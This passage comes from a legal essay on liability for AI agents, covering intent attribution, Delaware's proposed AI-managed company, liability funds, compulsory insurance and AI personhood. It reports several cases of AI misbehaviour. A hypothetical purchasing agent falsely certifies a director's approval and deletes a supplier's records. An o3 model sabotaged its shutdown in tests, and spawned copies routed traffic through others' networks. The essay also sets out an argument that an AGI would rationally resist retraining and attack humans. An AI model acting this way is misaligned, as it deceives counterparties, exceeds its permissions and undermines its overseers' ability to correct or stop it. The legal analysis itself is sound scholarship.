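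Gervais and Nay apply their factors mainly to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The company called the chatbot a neutral tool for users' creative expression. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims. Gervais and Nay argue that the chatbot's apparent empathy was designed to hold users' attention, so the boy's reliance on it was not accidental. Two of their factors, encouraging reliance and dealing with children, therefore count strongly against the company. But the main claims were for negligence and defective design, which do not require intention, so the case is little help in predicting how the factors would work in fraud.

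In the vendor's case, the first three factors favour attribution. The agent decided to open the account, treated the approval requirement as an obstacle to get round, and made the kind of formal statement vendors rely on. A court could treat the manufacturer as having lied and hold it liable for deceit, which would put the vendor in much the same position as if a clerk had lied.

One objection is that this effectively makes the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution applies only to one legal question at a time, leaves a human or company responsible, and gives the agent no rights. That is a good answer, but it does not address a more basic problem of fairness. When a company is liable for a clerk's fraud, the clerk was dishonest. Here a court would find a company fraudulent although no one in it had lied or known of a lie, and a business found to have committed fraud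 can lose its loans and customers.

The five factors also mix two questions. Initiative and persistence are evidence that conduct was purposeful. Being unable to explain an agent's behaviour may be a good reason to make the victim's case easier to prove, but it is not evidence that the behaviour was deliberate. None of the factors settles whether the intention belongs to the manufacturer or the developer.

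Gervais and Nay do not attribute an agent's intention to anyone for the purpose of punishment. For crimes, they would ask whether someone was reckless in deploying the agent, and they suggest new offences of exposing others to unjustifiable danger. They also argue that a company that deliberately avoids testing an agent in a high-risk field may be wilfully blind. That argument is unlikely to apply to the purchasing manager, who had never considered whether there was anything to test. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires deliberate action to avoid learning a fact.

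### The agent's behaviour as evidence

*Operational Agency* uses similar facts about the agent, but only as evidence of what humans intended, foresaw or neglected. The goals built into a system are evidence of what its makers intended. Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A court would draw a diagram connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and weight each connection by how much it contributed to the harm.

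This is more informative than looking only for an incriminating email. In antitrust law, for instance, a cartel requires an agreement between competitors. The paper applies its method to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and that the company designed its software to replace competition with coordination. On this analysis, the design helps to prove the agreement. But if the allegations are right, people at RealPage wanted coordination from the start, so the case is more like that of the fraudster with the invoices than that of the purchasing agent.

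The purchasing agent's goals were to keep bolts in stock and save money, and neither is evidence that anybody wanted to deceive a vendor. The other two kinds of evidence are more useful. Suppose the agent recorded in its log that no director had approved the account but ticked the box anyway, and the developer had built nothing to stop it. The developer was then probably careless, and perhaps reckless if it knew that this kind of thing happened. If a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the risk, and it would not have appeared in the agent's own predictions, *Operational Agency* accepts that no one is at fault.

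However, the evidence of foresight may apply too broadly. The paper suggests that developers who train a system on material about known risks cannot later claim ignorance of them. Large language models have learned from descriptions of every common kind of fraud, so almost every lie would count as foreseeable, and the protection for careful developers would mean little. The approach also gives developers a reason to stop an agent from recording its doubts, unless the law requires full records.

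### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the AI agent itself but give it no rights. The law would forbid agents to do many of the things it forbids people to do, and would require developers, at least in high-stakes settings, to build agents that refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade. After a stabbing with an ordinary knife, we blame only the stabber, but they think it would be reasonable to require this knife to retract its blade.

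They write mainly about future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. They are most confident about agents working in government, where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing and an agent that obeyed every order could make abuses of power much easier.

Several proposals address how to apply laws that depend on what someone knew or intended to AI agents. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever information someone had given it for the task. It could also read the reasoning that the agent wrote out before acting, though this may be inaccurate. Research into the internal workings of models might eventually provide better evidence.

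Alternatively, a legislature could remove the mental element. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to obtain property by a false or misleading written statement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a separate version for AI agents. An agent would break this rule if it made such a statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

The false approval would probably break the rule, since the agent had no information suggesting that a director had approved anything. But an agent cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so the sanctions would fall on people who developed, possessed, deployed or used an agent that was not designed to follow the law. A sceptic could say that the duty therefore belongs to those people, and that an ordinary safety regulation would achieve the same thing without treating software as if it had obligations.

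Giving agents legal duties could still help in civil claims. An agent could then commit a wrong for which the manufacturer was vicariously liable, and the vendor would regain the claim it lost when software replaced the clerk. O'Keefe and colleagues do not say that their proposal should change the general rules on liability, so a legislature would have to make that change separately.

They also acknowledge that the only beings they know of who have had legal duties without rights are enslaved people, such as Amy, who was convicted of stealing a letter. They reject slavery as a model, and they wonder whether people could keep refusing rights to agents that had become economically and socially important.

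### Who is left to punish

The four approaches lead to different defendants in the vendor's case, and they preserve tool status to different degrees:

| Approach | Who answers for the false approval | Effect on tool status |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The manufacturer or developer, if its conduct was unreasonable | Keeps strict tool status |
| Gervais and Nay | The manufacturer for deceit, but only a reckless person or company for a crime | Keeps tool status, but not strict tool status |
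| *Operational Agency* | Whoever the evidence shows was at fault, which may be no one | Keeps strict tool status, if the agent's behaviour is only evidence |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Whoever built, deployed or used an agent not designed to follow the law | Gives up tool status and keeps only non-personhood |

Gervais and Nay depart from treating agents strictly as tools because an agent's apparent purpose can turn a claim for carelessness into one for deceit, which increases what the manufacturer owes. *Operational Agency* would also depart from it if courts treated an agent's goals as conclusive proof of a human's intention. O'Keefe and colleagues can say that their agents are not legal persons because they define a person as having both rights and duties. If personhood is a bundle of separate positions, as Kurki argues, they have given agents some of those positions.

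None of the four approaches would punish a company that had designed and supervised its agent well and could not have expected the lie. This is easier to accept if the vendor gets its money back, since condemning software serves no purpose and a court can remove the incentive to tolerate lies by making the manufacturer repay the discount. It is harder to accept if there is nobody to repay it. All four approaches eventually need a human or company that can pay or be punished, but AI agents sometimes operate with no identifiable human in the responsible role, as the economist Shruti Rajagopalan points out in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

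Companies also cannot keep saying that nobody knew. If a developer learns that its agent falsely confirms a director's approval on one form in a hundred, the chance of at least one false statement over a thousand forms is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. In American tort law, people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to happen. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests limiting this rule to harm to a particular person or a small group, because otherwise a carmaker would intend every death it knows its cars will cause. The developer therefore probably does not intend to deceive any vendor, though it may well be reckless. Under *Derry v Peek*, not caring whether a statement is true is enough for deceit, and a manufacturer that had seen the same figures and still let the agent fill in forms would come close to that.

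## Would giving each agent its own fund or company work better?

Even if a court holds the right company responsible for an AI agent, that company may have no money. Some lawyers therefore propose setting money aside for each AI agent before it starts work, so that anyone it deals with or harms can claim from that money. In return, most of these proposals limit what the agent's owner can lose.

### A slave's fund for software

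SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), by the English technology lawyer Andrew Katz, proposed an early version of the fund. Katz asked whether, if a programming error made a share-trading or eBay-bidding program pay far too much, the sellers should be able to hold its owner to the inflated prices. Members of a closed market can settle such questions in advance by all signing the same agreement, but Katz thought this kept out too many potential traders. He preferred to adapt the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and that could cap his master's liability.

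Under Katz's scheme, an owner could register an agent and set up a fund for it, backed by an insurer or another financial institution. The register would show who owned the agent, how much the fund held and how much of that existing deals might use up. Registration would limit the owner's liability to the fund, whereas the owner of an unregistered agent would normally be liable for everything. If an agent had a fund of £10,000 and existing deals that might cost it £7,000, a seller could see that only £3,000 was left and turn down a larger order. The limit would probably not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

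Roman traders could not easily find out what a slave's fund contained or who else had a claim on it, so the register would be an improvement. But the parties to every deal would have to agree on the most that either could lose, and somebody would have to remove that sum from the register once the risk had passed. Katz suggested removing it after a time limit, or once both sides confirmed they were satisfied. Neither method helps with a loss no one bargained over, such as the supplier's deleted records, and Katz limited his proposal mainly to contracts.

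In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo called a similar fund a "digital peculium". He wanted to keep robots' decisions from ruining their owners, while assuring people who dealt with the robots that they would be paid. A fund can do both if it is large enough to cover the losses. If it isn't, the owner's liability is still capped at the fund's size, so someone else bears the remaining loss.

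### Companies with nobody in charge

Company law already lets people put a fixed sum into a venture and lose no more than that. In the mid-2010s the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the same law might also let software run a company alone. He focused on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write almost any decision-making procedure into its operating agreement. In Bayern's plan, someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a particular program's decisions, and then gives up membership. The program would then control a legal person that can own property and make contracts. Brensing notes that the American rules on forming an LLC do not expressly require the founder to be human.

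The last step is the weakest. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members, and a judge might refuse to enforce an agreement designed to avoid this. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, still took the possibility seriously enough to want a ban. LoPucki thought that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). But Wyoming and Tennessee have since passed laws that recognise organisations governed partly by computer code.

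An AI agent can run a business from day to day without Bayern's device. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. But an owner can't be certain how much of its own money is at risk when the agent makes a mistake.

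### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may offer owners that certainty. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The proposed bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow AICs only in a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox", in which officials could exempt participants from some state rules.

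Each AIC would have a single member. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new manager within 30 days. The AIC would dissolve if it had no member, whatever its operating agreement said, and one AIC could not own another. These clauses would rule out Bayern's ownerless company.

The AIC, rather than the AI agent, would own the property and owe the debts, so the draft mostly keeps the agent's legal status as a tool. But the draft also describes the manager as "an agent of the AIC" and, when "person" refers to the manager, defines the word to include an AI agent. The operating agreement would bind the AI agent, which would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. These clauses would make software a kind of legal agent with duties, although the draft contains no penalty that would apply to the software itself.

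The member would have to put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, which the draft doesn't specify. The AIC would need at least that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $300,000, it would need more than $400,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar assets. It would also have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business.

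In return, section 81-303 would protect the member, who, as in an ordinary LLC, would not owe the company's debts merely because of owning it. If the AIC had adequate capital when it acted, nobody could hold the member liable under agency law either, or solely because the AIC was the member's "instrumentality". A victim would naturally argue both that the AI-run company was only its owner's tool and that it was acting on the owner's behalf. The draft keeps a company responsible for the AI agent but blocks the reasoning that would normally make the person using a tool liable.

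The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The definition of "willful" also includes people who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also lose protection if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose stated in the AIC's public filing. The member could also be liable for its own conduct, so a victim could still argue that the member had chosen or instructed the AI agent carelessly.

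Section 81-103 of the draft also addresses the problem of intention. A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent held or could work out from its training and abilities. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. Suppose the purchasing agent had been managing an AIC when it falsely told a vendor that a director had approved an account. The vendor could use these presumptions to argue that the AIC had lied, and might recover the £6,000 discount as damages for deceit even though no human knew of the statement.

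The presumption of knowledge may be too wide. If asked the right questions, a large language model could work out a vast number of facts, such as whether a bolt infringes an obscure patent, but this doesn't mean it considered them. The presumption is also too narrow to help a victim whose losses exceed the AIC's money. It doesn't cover the member, so the victim would still have to show what the member knew or should have known.

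### Would the shield hold?

Two parts of the draft seem to conflict when a loss is larger than the AIC's assets. Suppose an AIC with $400,000 faces a $900,000 claim for harm it caused. Under section 81-303, the member does not owe this money, directly or indirectly. But the member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Possible liabilities count in the capital test, so the claim itself leaves the AIC short. Read literally, the draft requires the member to pay in enough to cover the whole claim, which would make the liability shield almost useless. A court could avoid this result by limiting the duty to ordinary trading losses, but the wording contains no such limit.

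In *Alternative Entities*, Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection. The conflict over capital supports her doubt, as does the fact that victims could still sue a member for its own carelessness. Jenkins objects to the aim itself, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

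If the shield did hold, victims might have trouble reaching anyone with money. In the trial, the member would have to be a company or another Delaware entity, not an individual, so it would usually have limited liability of its own. Applicants would have to prove they had adequate capital, but only the AIC would have to keep meeting that requirement. A member that later ran out of money could not put more into the AIC, even if a creditor had the right to make it do so.

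The trial would last 30 months, and no single test could run for more than 24. AICs could deal only with other businesses and organisations, and would first have to tell them about the liability shield and when the test would end. An AIC could also harm people who had no dealings with it, and they would get no such warning. Some victims could sue up to three years after a dissolved AIC published a notice inviting claims, but participants would have to keep their records for only two years after leaving the trial, so the evidence might be gone.

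### The draft and the *peculium*

Delaware's rules protect the fund better than Roman law did, but sometimes let the owner avoid a debt that a Roman master would have owed:

| | Roman *peculium* | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money | The master | The AIC |
| Minimum amount | None | A sum set by the state, on top of all liabilities |
| Taking money out | Allowed, unless meant to cheat creditors | Allowed only if the AIC keeps adequate capital |
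| Money owed to the owner | Repaid first, unless the owner knew of the trading and did not object | Repaid in the usual order of creditors |
| Deals the owner ordered | Owner liable in full | Usually only the AIC is liable |
| Benefits the owner received | Owner repays them | Owner repays improper payments it knew were improper |
| Harm to outsiders | Owner pays or surrenders the slave | AIC pays from its assets |

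The Roman rule on authorised deals was based on the idea that the seller relied on the master. Delaware's drafters could reply that an AIC's customers will know about the liability shield and can ask the member for a guarantee. That reply is reasonable for a supplier negotiating a large order, but not for someone whose records the AIC deletes.

The rule on benefits is harder to defend. An AIC's AI manager could decide on its own to pay the member. If the payment left the AIC with too little capital, the member could still keep the money unless the member had known the payment was improper. A Roman master had to repay what he had gained from a slave's deal even if he had not known about the deal. Delaware's version gives the member a reason not to look closely at the accounts, just as Roman masters had a reason to supervise loosely.

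Outsiders would also have to check the AIC's stated purpose, because the draft gives the AIC power to act only within it. They count as knowing everything in the AIC's public filings, even if they haven't read them. A seller who supplied goods for some other business might therefore face an argument that the AIC could not make the contract. By contrast, a Roman master had to put his notice where customers would see it.

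### The case for a trial

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a ban would fail. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, are two of the plan's main supporters. They fear that AI-run businesses would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. An AIC would give victims an identifiable company to sue, with capital behind it and officials able to shut it down.

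Both supporters have an interest in the result. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez told a state meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to revenues, according to Spotlight Delaware. Taxes and fees from companies already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, says that AI agents are already making deals with no clear party accountable when something goes wrong. That is true when nobody knows who is running an agent. But a manufacturer that openly uses an AI agent is already bound by the agent's contracts, and the AIC could put a company with less money in the manufacturer's place. The trial is also voluntary, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply. The draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark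 Zeberkiewicz, says that the liability shield is the incentive to take part.

Chesterman thinks such a shield would let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". Limited liability already tempts owners to take risks at other people's expense, and he expects giving AI agents their own companies to make this worse. Courts can sometimes hold the owners of an ordinary company liable if the owners used it for fraud or injustice. Delaware's draft keeps an exception for fraud, but as long as the company has adequate capital, it bars the argument that the company was merely its owner's instrument.

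The strongest reason for a trial is that nobody knows how a large number of AI-run companies would behave, and a short experiment among businesses is a fairly cautious way to find out. But the draft would make it hard for the public to learn from the results. Many of the records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have up to six months after the last test period to deliver its final report. If the trial started six months after the bill became law, it could run until the Act expired, and legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before reading the report.

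James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026 asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware Public Media also covered the inquiry in *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. State Representative Cyndie Romer expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it would create a new tax on companies.

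### How much does the owner need to lose?

A limit on liability affects how careful owners are as well as how much victims receive. Suppose an AI agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing a £1,000 loss. Its owner can reduce the chance to 1 per cent by spending £20 on better controls.

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing a £1,000 loss, and controls costing £20 would cut that chance to 1 per cent. An owner who is liable for the whole loss has an expected cost of £50 without the controls and £30 with them, so the owner buys them. If the owner can lose only £200, the expected cost is £10 without the controls and £22 with them, so the owner doesn't buy them. Victims then face a 5 per cent chance of an £800 shortfall.

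| Most the owner can lose | Expected cost without controls | Expected cost with controls | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £10 | £22 | No controls |
| £500 | £25 | £25 | Equal |
| £1,000 | £50 | £30 | Controls |

The controls cost £20 and reduce the chance of a loss by four percentage points, so they are worth buying only if the owner stands to lose more than £500. In general, the owner's potential loss must exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk. A fund of slightly more than £500 would therefore make this owner careful, but it would take £1,000 to pay the victim in full.

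A regulator setting the minimum would need to know what the precautions cost and how well they work, and both are hard to know for a new AI agent. The Delaware draft would require an AIC to have "sufficient capital" for its business, but it doesn't specify whether this means enough to pay ordinary bills or enough to pay for a serious accident. The second amount could be far larger for an agent with access to other companies' records.

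### Many companies, one model

A large enough fund can still fail if the owner divides the business. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI companies would be easy to split because creating another one costs almost nothing.

Suppose the business in the example has £600 in assets, all of it available to a victim. Controls that cost £20 and reduce the risk of an accident by four percentage points save the owner £24 on average, so the owner buys them. The owner then divides the business among ten companies, each with £60 and a tenth of the work. The overall chance of an accident is the same, but the company that causes it can lose only £60. The controls now save the owner only £2.40 on average, so the owner stops paying for them.

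Arbel and colleagues, who favour a type of AI-run company, expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage owners from splitting their businesses. This is plausible if every company needs a large fixed sum, but less so if smaller businesses need less. Delaware would charge each AIC $1,000 a year in tax, which is little to an owner trying to protect millions. The committee could refuse applications from owners who were splitting their businesses, but not if Delaware later allowed anyone to form an AIC. Zucca would instead add together the liability of all companies under common control, so that a victim could claim against the whole £600.

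Zucca also points out that unrelated owners may use the same AI model, a problem that combining each owner's companies doesn't solve. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a £1,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, an insurer covering all the companies expects about ten a year, costing £10,000, and will rarely see more than twenty. If they all come from one defect in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 million in the other. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with £20,000 in reserve, which would nearly always be enough for independent accidents, would be ruined when the shared defect caused its £1 million loss.

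Capital rules may not cover such a failure because it is rare. Under the standard Zucca discusses, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. If the defect had a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing each year, the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against it, and getting someone to prevent the defect would not reduce the capital it must hold.

The developer is best able to fix a defect in the model, but Zucca finds that current law makes it bear only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the developer to a lender that packages its loans and sells them to investors, and so cares less about whether borrowers repay. Such lenders often have to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. If deployers could pay £500,000 of the £1 million loss, a developer with a 5 per cent share of the rest would pay £25,000. Zucca thinks the developer should bear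 nearly all of the remaining £500,000, and the full £1 million if nobody can check how much safety work it does.

The Delaware draft has no special rule for developers, so this part of the problem would remain. Zucca's solution would be expensive, particularly for a developer if thousands of companies had adapted its model in ways the developer never saw. But his paper covers defects in the model itself, so a deployer that gave a sound model unnecessary access to a supplier's records would still have to pay for its own mistake.

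### Which agent did it?

Giving each AI agent its own fund or company requires a way to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents tell the householder that the home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

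The seventeen copies might count as one agent or seventeen, and those built on other companies' models might be separate agents or members of the same team. A fund attached to one copy would be worthless if the copy's owner could move the work to another copy as soon as someone made a claim.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which groups AI systems into agents with stable goals so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them.

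Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would act by presenting a secure digital certificate. The AI manager could give other agents limited keys, such as one for purchases up to $100, and outsiders could check a national register to see what each key permitted. Anything an agent did with a valid key would bind the A-corp, which could not argue that the agent had exceeded its instructions. This is safer for outsiders than Delaware's rule on stated purposes.

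With the register, the vendors could have checked whether the purchasing agent's key allowed it to open trade accounts, and rejected its applications if it did not. But the register doesn't require a separate company for each agent. The same register could list keys issued by the manufacturer, which would remain liable for everything its agent did.

Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability by default, although they would accept a stricter rule if experience supported one. They argue that liability cannot deter harm that owners had no practical way to prevent, and that limiting it would encourage people to use A-corps. But an owner who can't supervise every step can still decide what the agent can access, or whether to use an agent for the job at all. Full liability affects those decisions even if the owner could not have stopped the particular mistake.

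For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on an AI agent's need for money and computing power to pursue its goals. An A-corp's manager would have reason to share the company's keys only with agents likely to use its resources as the manager wanted. A-corps that shared their keys carelessly would run out of money and disappear. Those that survived would behave like single agents, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources.

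They cite some evidence that models respond to what happens to their copies. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. This result does little to show that an AI agent would act carefully to protect a company's bank balance.

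Even an A-corp that responded perfectly to incentives would behave like the owner in the earlier example. With only £200 to lose, it would have no reason to spend £20 on controls. And if careless A-corps disappear because they run out of money, some of the people they harmed will probably not be compensated.

Agents with no known owner would be a problem for any voluntary scheme. Arbel and colleagues point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and that some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check that registration, much as banks check their customers' identities. An unregistered agent would then struggle to buy computing power.

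Mandatory registration would still miss some of the worst cases. If an agent doesn't use the A-corp's certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". The purchasing agent deleted the supplier's data with a log-in for the supplier's own portal, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are unlikely to have presented a certificate first. Victims would have to trace the operator themselves and sue on ordinary legal grounds.

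### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could protect victims without giving AI agents their own funds or companies by requiring anyone who deploys an agent to insure against the harm it causes, as drivers must insure their cars. The deployer would remain responsible, and the law would still treat the agent as a thing. Alexander and colleagues mention compulsory insurance as a safeguard that could accompany AI personhood, because victims might otherwise have to sue AI systems with no assets. But insurance doesn't depend on personhood, and a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots listed it separately from the idea of making the most advanced robots "electronic persons".

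Insurance can also make poor owners careful. Suppose the law requires the earlier owner, who has only £200 to lose, to carry £1,000 of cover. If the insurer can check the controls, it might charge £50 without them and £10 with them, ignoring its own costs and profit. The owner then pays £30 in total with the controls and £50 without them, and so buys them. The victim receives the full £1,000 either way.

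If the insurer can't see whether the owner has put the controls in place, it has to charge every owner the same, and the owner saves nothing by spending the £20. Insurers usually deal with this by making customers pay the first part of each claim. Here that part would have to exceed £500, which an owner with £200 could not pay. Compulsory insurance therefore works best if the insurer can inspect the agent's permissions and records, and can refuse to cover, for example, an agent with unnecessary power to delete data.

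Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, so they may at first charge too much or refuse to cover them. SCL's article describes a sensible way to start, in which the owner deposits the whole fund with a financial institution and insurance replaces part of the deposit as the agent's risks become clearer. Katz credited the deposit idea to Giovanni Sartor and the insurance idea to Curtis Karnow.

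Delaware's draft leaves insurance optional, and its insurance clause mainly protects the member rather than paying victims. An AIC would also generally have to reimburse its member for liabilities and costs that came from being the member, which could use up money victims were trying to claim. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests AICs would present an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance. Such policies normally pay when someone sues the people who manage a company, and an AIC's manager is software.

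An ordinary insurer would struggle to cover a defect that affected every company using a popular model. American nuclear law deals with very large losses by requiring each reactor operator to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute. A similar pool of AI developers could pay for a shared failure, although careful developers would object to paying for careless ones unless each developer's contribution depended on its safety record.

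Car insurance suggests a way to compensate victims of AI agents that nobody can trace. In Britain, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on deployers' insurance policies could pay for a similar fund for these victims. The fund would need to limit payouts for large business losses, because one anonymous agent could damage thousands of companies in an afternoon and the fund would have nobody to recover the money from.

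## Should AI agents ever be legal persons?

An AI agent with its own fund, or even its own company to manage under Delaware's draft law, is still legally a thing. A more radical proposal would make the agent itself a legal person, able to own the money, owe the debts and be sued.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Alexander and colleagues see this as a practical device rather than a grant of human rights. The victim could claim compensation from the robot even if nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault.

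In April 2018 more than 150 experts from 14 European countries signed an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they could find no legal model that fitted. A robot with the legal status of a human would have human rights, such as a right to payment for its work. A robot with the legal status of a company would need humans to represent and direct it, but the Parliament wanted the new status for robots that acted without human direction.

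The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position in a resolution on liability, which started from the principle that AI systems have no legal personality. Chesterman considers the 2017 suggestion a publicity stunt, like Saudi Arabia's decision that year to grant citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia.

The letter relied on an old distinction between companies and natural persons. Legislatures create companies because they are useful, choose their rights, and can dissolve them. Humans are natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are, so a baby whose birth the state fails to register is still a person. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold rights, but held them differently from a human being because it had no soul.

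Arguments for giving AI agents company-style personhood often fail to support giving them natural personhood, and vice versa. The case for company-style personhood depends on what it would achieve, for example whether more victims would get paid. Natural personhood depends on what the agents are, so an agent that deserved it would deserve it even if that was inconvenient for everyone else.

### Choosing from the bundle

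*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and three colleagues, proposes dropping this distinction. It treats all personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve problems. Property works this way, since someone can have the right to use land but not to sell it. A legislature could likewise let an AI agent make contracts and hold it liable for damages without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

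Leibo and his colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They would make such an agent a legal person with a registered or cryptographic identity, so that claimants could find it. A court could then seize its money or "arrest" its software, as admiralty courts arrest ships.

A different bundle might consist mostly of duties people owe the AI. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. The paper describes a hypothetical family that spends decades consulting an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and comes to feel similar obligations towards it.

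Alexander and colleagues reply that the legal person in such cases is the organisation of humans that the law sets up to act for the river, not the river itself. New Zealand, for instance, appoints two people to speak for the Whanganui. An AI agent without an owner has no such people, and declaring it a person would not supply them. The comparison with ships doesn't require personhood either, because a court can hear a case against property that has no rights. In 1941 an American court heard one against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Suing the goods let the court deal with them whatever their owner did.

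A court could take an ownerless agent's money while still treating the agent as a thing. Legal personhood would let creditors recover more only if the agent kept earning. Suppose it has £5,000, causes a £50,000 loss and makes a profit of £1,000 a month. A claim against the money alone yields £5,000. A judgment against the agent as a debtor could also reach its later profits, which would pay off the remaining £45,000 in 45 months. But this assumes that the agent keeps working for its creditor's benefit and doesn't move its business to a new copy with a new identity.

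### Rights as a reason to cooperate

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving some future AI systems rights to protect people. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Salib and Goldstein define as systems that are at least as intelligent as humans and can carry out long plans, whether or not they are conscious. They expect many of these systems to have goals that differ from ours.

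Under present law, a company would own its AGI. If the AGI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would want to replace or retrain it to raise the overlap to 80 per cent. The AGI could foresee this and would have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

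The following payoffs, invented for illustration, have this structure. In each cell, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AGI holds back | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AGI gets more by attacking whether the humans hold back (4 instead of 3) or attack (1 instead of 0), so it attacks. The humans reason in the same way, so each side ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

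Salib and Goldstein don't think threats of punishment would change this, because the AGI already expects humans to switch it off. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. The AGI couldn't rely on people to respect that right as AI became more powerful, and the right would help the AGI only at people's expense.

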